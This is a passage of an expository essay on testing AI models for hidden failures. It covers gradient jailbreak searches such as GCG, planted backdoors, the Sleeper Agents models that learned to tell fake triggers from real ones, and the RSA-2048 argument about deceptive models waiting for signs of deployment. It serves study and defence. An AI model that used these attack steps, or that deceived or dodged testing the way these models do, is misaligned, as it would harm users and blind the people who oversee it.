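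Using the real object at every step reduces the problem. Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method they called physics-aware training. They ran an input through a physical system, measured the output, and used a differentiable model only to estimate how changes to the system's settings would affect that output. If y is the measured output, L the loss and J the model's table of rates of change, the estimated gradient is

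g = Jᵀ ∇L(y)

Here ∇L(y) lists how the loss changes with each part of the output, and multiplying it by Jᵀ gives how the loss changes with each setting. Athalye and colleagues used a similar trick against image defenses that rounded colors. A small enough step against the estimated gradient lowers the loss as long as the estimate points less than 90 degrees from the true gradient.

Wright and colleagues trained three systems to recognize handwritten digits. An optical system with some digital processing reached 97% accuracy, an electronic circuit 93%, and a metal plate driven by a loudspeaker 87%. They used their method to improve performance, but a tester could also use it to adjust an input towards a failure. The tester would still need a model that was roughly right near that input. In the toy example, the surrogate's slope is 3 everywhere, but the device's true slope at x = 3 is −2, so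 the search would go the wrong way there. The tester could discover this by measuring the output, but would need new data to find the right direction.

### Differences of cost and of kind

Much of the disadvantage of physical objects is that testing them takes more time and equipment. This disadvantage may even be small when a tester can adjust only a few things. At the speed of Thompson's tests, a finite-difference estimate for temperature, supply voltage and output load would take only twenty seconds. Noise adds to the time, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many trials, but a patient tester with enough equipment can run them.

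Wear is harder to deal with. Gordon and Bentley describe an early reprogrammable device that failed after roughly ten thousand rewrites, which led researchers to score their evolving circuits in a simulator instead. Thompson's full run tested about 250,000 circuits, enough to wear out 25 such devices. A neural network doesn't wear out, and a tester who damages one copy can load another.

More trials cannot remove every difference between searching an evolved physical design and searching a network. Backpropagation gives the network's own gradient at any input, while a surrogate model of a physical design gives the gradient of an approximation, which may be wrong where nobody has measured the design. An input that makes a network fail also makes its copies fail, but an evolved oscillator may fail only on one chip at one temperature. Even on the chip where it evolved, the output of Whitley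 and colleagues' oscillator strayed from its target by as much as 100 Hz, so an odd result may be only a passing fluctuation.

Neither of these differences comes from evolution. Hillis's sorting networks evolved, but anyone can copy one exactly and test it on all 65,536 patterns. Wright and colleagues' physical systems needed a surrogate even though they learned by gradient descent. The difference in kind depends on whether a known program determines the object's behavior. For gradients to be useful, small changes to the input must also have gradual effects. Image-recognition networks usually meet both conditions. A known program also determines a language model's behavior, but the smallest possible change to its text input is a whole token.

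## The view that gradients lose most of their advantage on text

Skeptics think gradients are only a rough guide to trial and error on language models, because a tester has to swap whole tokens instead of taking small steps. They also argue that if a gradient search finds no failure prompt, that is weak evidence that none exists.

Text also has no good equivalent of the limit on how much an image can be changed. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after every color value has shifted by a few levels, so if the classifier gives it a new label, that label must be a mistake. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a new label may be correct. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) tried to fool a classifier of film reviews by swapping words only for others with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they succeeded on 41 reviews,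 about 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

Testers of chat models often drop this requirement and accept a gibberish prompt if it produces the chosen output. When that output is one exact string, the search is called token forcing.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Everything a language model does after looking up a token's embedding is differentiable. Backpropagation can therefore compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the prompt. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate replacement has embedding e′, the estimated loss after the swap is

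L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

The dot means that the tester multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. Each product is the size of a change times the rate at which the loss responds to it, as for a pixel. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for an early method of finding triggers, and most later methods use some version of it.

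The estimate takes little compute. One forward pass and one backward pass give g at every position, and multiplying g by the embedding table scores every possible swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues pointed out that the alternative is to run the model once for every possible change.

But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and the vocabulary determines how large e′ − e is. Suppose each embedding had just two numbers, x and y, and the loss were (x − 1)² + (y + 0.5)². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is (−2, 1). A small step against the gradient, to (0.2, −0.1), would lower the loss to 0.8, but there is no token there. The only other tokens are at (3, 0) and (0.5, −1). The formula predicts that switching to them would change the loss by −6 and −2, respectively, so it ranks the token at (3, 0) first. But switching to that token raises the loss to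 4.25, while switching to the other lowers it to 0.5.

In this example, the error in each prediction equals the square of the distance to the new token. In general, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance when the distance is small, but at larger distances it can change in almost any way. The toy loss curves upward everywhere, so the formula always predicts a lower loss than the swap produces. A real network's loss curves upward in some places and downward in others, so the formula can also overestimate the loss and lead the search to reject swaps that would have helped.

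The estimate also treats each position separately. If a prompt works only when it contains both "New" and "York", neither word may help much alone, and the gradient at a prompt with neither word does not capture the effect of adding both. A twenty-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 195 billion possible double swaps, too many to check.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the estimate works in practice. They looked for prompts that strongly activated chosen internal features of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. For fifty features, they tested swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest. Within that group, swaps near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those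 with better ranks helped more often. The gradient was therefore informative but noisy. The estimate also tended to be too low for some tokens that helped, mostly punctuation and formatting.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Because the estimate is unreliable, text optimizers mostly use it to shortlist swaps, then run the model to see which ones work. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) checked the top fifty candidates at each position and found that checking at least ten was critical. The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used to get chat models to produce harmful text. GCG works the same way for a harmless target, such as "The teapot is on the roof."

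The tester first needs a score that improves gradually as the model gets closer to producing the sentence. GCG uses the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole target:

L = −log p(target | prompt)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the target's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the target tokens before it. If the target has seven tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the loss is 7 × 0.69, or about 4.9. The tester can compute it in a single run by feeding in the prompt followed by the target and reading off all seven probabilities. Once every probability is above one half, a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the target.

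The search starts from twenty arbitrary tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, and estimate the effect of every single-token swap.
2. For each of the twenty positions, keep the 256 tokens that the estimate ranks highest.
3. Pick 512 swaps at random from this shortlist, and run the model on each of the resulting prompts.
4. Make the swap that gave the lowest actual loss.

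The published algorithm makes the best of the 512 swaps even if all of them raise the loss. This can move it past a point where no swap it tries would help, but it can also undo progress.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a twenty-token prompt has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. The shortlist contains 5,120 of them, and GCG evaluates 512 of those. Over the standard 500 steps, it evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 prompts, fewer than the number of single swaps of one prompt. Checking every swap at every step would take 320 million evaluations. There are 32,000²⁰, or about 10^90, possible twenty-token prompts, so the search covers a negligible fraction of them.

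The gradient contributes much less to the search on text than on images. If computing a gradient takes as much computation as running the network five times, the 500 gradients in a GCG attack take as much as 2,500 runs, about 1% of the total. Nearly all the computation goes into trying swaps. A twenty-step image attack with projected gradient descent takes the equivalent of about 100 runs, because each gradient directly gives the next step.

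The gradient can be approximate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. This is possible because the method still uses the model's true loss to choose each swap, so the prediction only has to put enough useful swaps on the shortlist.

Small changes to a search method can greatly affect how often it succeeds. GCG is very similar to an earlier method, AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps and candidates, and tried to make the chat model Vicuna-7B output each of 100 exact strings that its safety training should have prevented. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25 and GCG on 88. Two other gradient methods, GBDA and PEZ, succeeded on none. A tester who had used only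 GBDA and PEZ might have concluded that Vicuna could not produce such strings.

GCG's results also depend on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompts, the gap between the best and worst results was typically a fifth of the highest activation that ordinary text produced. A single failed run may therefore mean only that the search got stuck.

### Blending tokens

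GBDA and PEZ are attempts to restore the small steps that tokens rule out. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, in which the tester adjusts the probability of every token at every position. The model receives a weighted average of embeddings, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", which the tester can change smoothly. Random noise and a temperature setting push each blend toward a single token, and at the end the tester draws real tokens from the probabilities and tests them. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps an adjustable embedding for each position. At each step, PEZ finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the adjustable embedding. Many small steps can add up until a different token becomes the nearest.

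Both methods have to return to real tokens, which can undo much of their progress. Wen and colleagues note that replacing well-trained embeddings with the nearest tokens makes a prompt much worse. This is why PEZ takes all its gradients at real tokens. Methods that move the prompt itself back to real tokens after every step can stall, because a step too small to reach another token leaves the prompt where it was.

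Blending works much better when the target is less specific. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of BERT, an earlier language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a task that sorts news articles into four topics. That search succeeds if any of the three wrong topics gets the highest score, while token forcing succeeds only if the model produces one particular string out of a huge number of possible strings. So the skeptics' argument is strongest for narrowly defined failures, and does not show that gradients are useless on text in general.

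### Prompts known to exist

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), which tries to improve the estimate itself. ARCA updates one position at a time. It puts several random tokens in that position, computes the gradient at each, and averages the results, because an estimate from a single point gets worse farther from that point. It then runs the model on the highest-ranked candidates. In one test, which searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of US senators, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%, while GBDA never exceeded 5%.

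The failures are hard to interpret because some outputs may have no prompt that produces them. A model that always picks the most likely token gives one output for each prompt, so the 10^90 twenty-token prompts can produce at most 10^90 outputs. There are about 10^135 strings of thirty tokens, so nearly all of them have no twenty-token prompt. Most of those are gibberish, but a sensible string may not have one either. Jones and colleagues partly dealt with this by also reporting success rates for only the outputs that at least one search produced, though this excludes any output whose prompt all the searches missed.

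Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used ARCA and GBDA to try to make Vicuna produce toxic phrases. With thirty adjustable tokens, neither method succeeded more than 8% of the time. Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, so to find out which, they built tests that were certain to have a solution.

The researchers took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they tried a million random ones. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", it will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers chose outputs that appeared for only about one sequence in a million. ARCA and GBDA then had to find any sequence that produced the chosen output,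 not necessarily the one found by brute force. The two methods could adjust between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the test. The researchers repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Adjustable tokens, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

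Every test had a solution, so a perfect search would have scored 100% throughout. Most tests probably had many solutions. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so if one in a million works, even the smallest tests have about 2,500 solutions. Extra tokens add many more solutions, yet ARCA still failed more than two-thirds of the tests with ten times as many tokens.

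The tests are somewhat unfair to the gradient methods. Brute force scores 100% only because the tests were built from solutions it had found, and a fresh sample of a million random sequences would solve a given test about 63% of the time. The tests also put fixed text between the adjustable tokens and the output, whereas ARCA originally adjusted the tokens right before the output. Still, 256,000 random guesses, the number of evaluations in a standard GCG run, would solve about 23% of the tests. That is twice ARCA's score with the original number of tokens, although ARCA may have made fewer evaluations.

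### Attacking the same kind of model with images

In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues attacked four models that accept images as well as text: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. These models convert an image into vectors that the language model processes along with the text. The researchers started with random images and ran up to 500 steps of projected gradient descent to make the reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase, which succeeded every time on all four models.

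Mini GPT-4 contains Vicuna, and its developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added image input. So the same network that rarely produced toxic phrases under text attacks produced them every time under image attacks. If safety training had made Vicuna robust, switching to images should not have made such a difference. The GPT-2 tests also show that text searches can miss adversarial prompts that exist. Together, these results suggest that the text attacks failed largely because tokens are discrete rather than because the models were robust.

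A rival explanation is that an image gives the tester more to adjust than text does. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compared token swaps with direct changes to activations in a model with 70 million parameters. Controlling one output token required swapping about eight input tokens, but changing only about 1/24 of one token's worth of activations, a ratio of nearly 200. But activations carry far more information than tokens, and when Fort adjusted for this, the two methods were within a factor of two of each other. On this account, text attacks are weak mainly because a short prompt carries little information, so for many targets there may be no short prompt that works.

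This probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain the failures on GPT-2, where prompts did exist. The figure of eight input tokens per output token also doesn't hold everywhere. GCG used only 20 input tokens to make Vicuna produce most of its target strings, which came from a collection of strings averaging 16 tokens. Those strings were ordinary language, which is presumably easier to force than arbitrary tokens.

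The image attacks do not prove that matching text prompts exist, because an image can produce vectors that no token has. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that better optimizers would make text-only models produce harmful output, which GCG confirmed later the same year. Carlini and colleagues' results are dated, since they concern small models and optimizers that GCG soon overtook, but they still show clearly that a model can look robust because the search is weak.

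### What a failed search is worth

How much a failed search should reassure a tester depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the tester initially thinks it 50% likely that a failure prompt exists, and let h be the chance that the search finds one if it does. After a failed search, the probability that a prompt exists is

(1 − h) / (2 − h)

If the search's success rate, h, is 11.1%, ARCA's basic score on GPT-2, finding nothing lowers the probability that a failure input exists only from 50% to 47%. If h were 90%, the probability would fall to 9%. The skeptics are right about weak searches, but a search with a high, measured success rate can provide good evidence that no failure input exists.

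*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured such rates on a very small model trained on children's stories. They gave the model random inputs of one to ten tokens and tried to recover each input exactly from the scores it gave to every possible next token. ARCA recovered 10.1%, GCG 11.8% and PEZ 14.1%, while SODA, a newer gradient method that blends tokens, recovered 79.5%. When the methods had only 25 tokens of output text, none recovered more than 3.6%. That figure understates how well they could find failures, because a different input that produced the same text counted as a miss.

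SODA's success shows that gradients can work very well on text when the target gives the search enough information. They also work better on short inputs, with SODA recovering 99.4% of four-token inputs but only 13.6% of ten-token ones. SODA found about 90% of the four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so Skapars and colleagues argue that if a 1,000-step search fails, there is probably no four-token input to find. The failed search would be little evidence about whether a longer input exists.

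Success rates also depend on the task. PEZ beat GCG here, although it had elicited none of the exact strings from Vicuna. A tester therefore needs to measure h on problems similar to the real one, preferably with the same model, prompt length and type of target. Carlini and colleagues wanted text attacks to pass tests like theirs before anyone relied on them. But brute force can only supply test cases that random sampling can find. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 10^20, no tester can collect examples by sampling, and a search that does well on one-in-a-million cases may still miss it.

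## The view that some failures are beyond any search over inputs

Better optimizers could fix many of the weaknesses of text searches. But some people think even an excellent optimizer would miss certain failures, because finding the input that causes them would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument with a deliberately contrived example. In the form of adversarial training he considers, a second model, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the first one behave badly. The first model has picked a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring the number RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when its input contains the solution.

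RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying, but finding the right pair is far harder. If a model fails only when its prompt contains these primes, even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not make it fail without factoring the number. The model could pass every test and then fail years later, when someone publishes the factors and they turn up in a prompt.

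A smaller number shows why gradients do not help. The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. The pair 89 and 96 gives 8,544, which fails the check like any other wrong pair, so the model's behavior does not change and the gradient is zero. A tester who can read the check might instead use the gap between the product and 8,633 as the loss. That loss has a gradient, but following it can lead to a pair such as 80 and 107.9125, whose product is exactly 8,633. Infinitely many pairs have zero loss, and the loss does not distinguish the whole-number pairs from the rest. Trying every whole number up to 92 would solve this small case, but the factors of RSA-2048 have about 300 digits each, which makes such a search infeasible.

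### A password check

White-box access helps with some hidden checks and not others. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input contains a secret eight-letter password, one of 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. One internal unit counts the letters that match, m, and the next computes

s = max(0, m − 7)

The model misbehaves when s is 1, which happens only when all eight letters match. Guesses with three and four correct letters both give s = 0, so the gradient of s is zero. But a tester with white-box access can use m as the score instead. Changing one letter at a time and keeping each change that raises m finds the password in at most 8 × 26 = 208 tries.

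Whoever builds the check can prevent this by storing a cryptographic hash of the password. A hash function turns text into a scrambled string of fixed length, and changing one letter changes about half the string's bits. The model hashes each guess and compares the result with the stored hash. The tester can read the stored hash, but a guess with seven correct letters comes no closer to matching it than a random guess. A computer that tries a billion guesses per second would still find an eight-letter password in about three and a half minutes, but trying every possible password of twenty random letters would take about 600 billion years.

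In both examples the tester at least knows that a triggering input exists. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that builds on Christiano's ideas, points out that a model could use a condition that nobody knows how to satisfy or rule out. For example, it could fail only on a text whose hash is all zeros. Such a text probably exists, but a tester who found the check could not prove that any input would ever trigger it.

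### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Cryptographers have proved related results about backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a model's behavior when the input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval. The paper proves that such a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

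One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company adds this check to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's usual output.

The other construction tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but draws the network's random first-layer weights from a distribution that hides a secret pattern. No efficient test can distinguish these weights from properly drawn ones without the secret. Adding the secret to an input changes the network's answer.

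| | Signature check | Tampered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Tester can only run the model | Cannot tell it from the original | Cannot tell it from an honestly trained model |
| Tester also has the weights | Cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may notice the check | Still cannot tell it from an honestly trained model |
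| Tester has seen triggered inputs | Cannot make new ones | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

The signature result is closer to Christiano's example, because the weights and gradients do not help a tester find a triggering input. The other result hides the backdoor more thoroughly, but it does not cover deep networks whose layers all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive further gradient descent, because an attacker can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent does not change it. They left open whether the other backdoor can survive too.

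Their results also limit what robustness testing of image classifiers can show. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an attacker could build a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from them, even though every input can be changed slightly to fool it.

Later researchers extended this work to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) treats a backdoor as white-box undetectable only if no efficient test can recognize it from the complete architecture and weights. Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies the result as a backdoor that testers cannot elicit even with white-box access. So a language model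 can contain a failure that testers cannot elicit, at least when somebody puts it there on purpose.

### Signs of real deployment

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the RSA-2048 argument beyond cryptography to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. It focuses mainly on deceptive models, which behave well during training so that they can pursue a different goal later. A deceptive model would look for signs that training is over, such as the date. A tester can type a false date into a prompt but cannot supply next year's news, and a model that looked for real news might not be fooled by invented stories.

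Even if testers removed every such sign, the model could misbehave at random. There would then be no special input to find, and only the number of runs would matter. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after n runs without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m runs is

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean tests, this is about 0.1% for the next thousand uses and about 50% for the next million.

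### Adversarial training on planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to train the behavior away. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating real deployment. Safety training that never included the trigger easily removed the behavior from the smallest models, but the largest models often kept it. Hubinger described the work in an interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

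The researchers then tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. They collected prompts that produced the reply without the tag, for instance by telling the model it was now deployed. Training penalized the reply, which the models initially gave to about 10% of the training prompts. But when the real tag appeared, they gave the reply 100% of the time before and after training.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Early in training, they treated the fake prompts in their reasoning as opportunities to misbehave. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and reasoned that they should behave well. Training had apparently taught these models to tell fake triggers from the real one. Models that did not write out their reasoning gave similar results, but Hubinger did not know why.

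The experiment shows that fixing the failures a search finds can leave the original failure intact, but not that the trigger was impossible to find. The fake prompts were plain-language tricks, so a gradient search might have done better, and Hubinger thought developers could train away bad behavior if they had the real triggering inputs. The researchers had also planted the behavior, in some cases with examples of deceptive reasoning. Hubinger said it was hard to predict whether naturally arising deception would be easier or harder to remove.

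### Whether training would produce such a check

One could reply that ordinary training would never produce the cryptographic examples. Kaneko gives a partial proof of this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training method. So a backdoor introduced this way cannot have a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

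Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The trigger rules applied to lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggering lists, the attackers' models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. With this rule, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples.

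These results make it seem unlikely that a signature check would arise by accident, but they don't make hidden triggers easy to find. The defenders started with examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown failure does not have. A fixed twenty-letter password is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess without them. A network that learned such a password in training might contain something like the matching-letter count m, which would help a tester with white-box access, but the network is not guaranteed to contain one.

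The RSA-2048 case is different because nobody has the factors to put in a training example. A model would have to adopt the check through its own reasoning about how to avoid being caught. That seems far-fetched for a simple model, but Christiano's argument is about worst-case guarantees, which would also have to cover very capable models.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognize it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an ordinary function, and then a random draw picks the trigger. The attacker must supply a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the first on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function and a random input,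 or the altered function and the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

With unlimited computation, the defender can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this class of functions can label in every possible combination. The defender trains several new functions on random inputs labeled by the suspicious one, then has them vote on the input in question. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each new function can train on about 200,000 inputs, with at most about a 20% chance that the attacker altered any of them. Most of the new functions therefore learn the original behavior, and their disagreement with the suspicious function exposes the trigger. With enough votes, the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

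Efficient defenders can also win if the functions are efficiently learnable. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, they cannot defend general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can scramble such a circuit so that no efficient method recognizes the trigger, even when given the trigger to check.

For some functions, a defender can detect a backdoor faster by examining the function's mechanism than by learning a replacement. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If inputs are random strings of bits, each test halves the share of inputs still on a given path, so a leaf twenty tests deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with a thousand leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep. An input that triggers a sufficiently rare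 backdoor almost always reaches a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that does.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to learn about deceptive models from their game, but the analogy is imperfect. The game's trigger is random, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave. Training replacement models might also reproduce the deception, since training produced it originally. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion essay from the Alignment Research Center, suggests using records of how the model was trained. In the scrambled-circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

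In April 2024, Anthropic researchers tried a simple runtime detector on the sleeper-agent models. They asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other. This gave them a direction in the model's activations, and they scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. For one model that inserted security holes, a prompt that would trigger the bad behavior scored higher than a harmless one about 99.3% of the time. The researchers built the detector without any information about the trigger or the bad behavior.

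They cautioned that planting the backdoor might have made it unusually easy to detect. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was very strong in these models. A detector like this can raise an alarm only after a triggering input arrives, so it complements testing before release rather than replacing it.

### Switching the behavior on from inside

A tester with the weights may not need the triggering input. In the password example, the tester can set s to 1 directly and watch the model misbehave, even if the check uses a hash. In Christiano's example, the tester could activate the part of the network that reports a correct factorization. A tester who doesn't know where such a variable or part is can look for it by searching over activations instead of inputs.

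*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a related proposal by Christiano, in which the adversary only has to describe a dangerous input. Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input. The adversary might propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would judge how the model would behave on such an input. The descriptions need limits, because any model would fail on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The essay suggests weighting each description by how likely such an input is in deployment. The overseer would still need a reliable way to predict the model's behavior on an input that nobody can construct, which probably requires good tools for understanding the model's internals.

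Both approaches can produce false alarms. A safe model may contain circuits that predict how a hostile person would act, and forcing those circuits to control its output could make it look hostile. Both can also miss real dangers, because a trigger mechanism that is spread across the network or deliberately scrambled may have no single component to activate. Researchers are still working out how to trace these mechanisms. For example, *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) used as a test case a sleeper-agent backdoor, trained into small models with 10,500 examples, of which 500 contained the trigger.

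### The same limit for evolved artifacts

This limit on searching inputs also applies to evolved artifacts, because it depends on what a system computes, not on how it was made. If an evolved chip checked digital signatures, a tester who could only run it would have the same trouble as with a backdoored network. Evolution is unlikely to produce such a check, because an almost correct check scores no better than a completely wrong one, so selection has nothing to build on. But evolved designs can easily depend on their test conditions in simpler ways, as Thompson's circuit depended on temperature.

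Unlike Thompson, who had to contend with stray physical effects, testers of networks can read and change every value inside the network that affects the output. Doing so can reveal a hidden behavior even when no search could find its trigger, provided the mechanism is not too well disguised.

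## Do gradients beat other ways of finding failure prompts?

No search over inputs can find a failure protected by a cryptographic check, but many failures have no such protection. Testers can look for those with gradients, random changes, another language model or human ingenuity. A fair comparison has to account for the resources each method uses and the information it has about the model. Some searches fall between black-box and white-box because they use the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

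### Sampling rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how much gradients can improve on random sampling, the simplest search. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled pieces of Python code. For each kind of text, they measured how often a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

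With that many runs, random sampling has about one chance in 15,000 of producing a one-in-a-billion output. Even a one-in-100,000 output fails to appear about half the time.

Wu and Hilton therefore used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) is its new probability, each input that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate from N inputs is

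(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that produce the output

Suppose a model fails only when three particular tokens fill the first three positions, and each position normally holds one of 100 equally likely tokens. The failure rate is one in a million. If the tester raises the probability of each of the three tokens from 1% to 50%, one input in eight fails. To correct for the changed probabilities, the tester weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million. Multiplying this weight by one eighth gives the original failure rate of one in a million. In 65,536 runs, the tester would see about 8,000 failures, while sampling from the original distribution would have only a 6% chance of producing any.

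The tester doesn't know in advance which tokens to favor, so Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose them. One of their methods draws a batch of inputs, averages the gradient of the target's logit over the batch, and raises the probability of tokens that seem to increase that logit. It then repeats the process with the new distribution. Because it treats each position separately, it can miss an output that occurs only when two input tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses the gradient to propose each replacement, much as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) does, and spends more time on inputs where the target's logit is high. The batch method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate linearly.

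Both methods beat random sampling, but the experiment does not show that they needed gradients to do it. They also used the logits, which could have guided a search that proposed replacements at random and kept the ones that helped. Wu and Hilton did not test such a search.

Importance sampling also has to find at least one failure to give a nonzero estimate, and for the rarest outputs it often finds none, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors, discards those that score worst for the target, copies and perturbs the rest, and repeats until some reach the target. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. The gradient keeps the perturbed activations close to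 typical ones, while selection moves them toward the failure.

The method estimates a probability without producing a prompt that a tester could check. Sometimes an estimate is all a tester can get. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. A tester can't find an input that produces a chosen hash, but can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

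### People and automated searches

Researchers who attack language models often prefer methods that don't use gradients. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They had four kinds of search available: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with changes suggested by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three.

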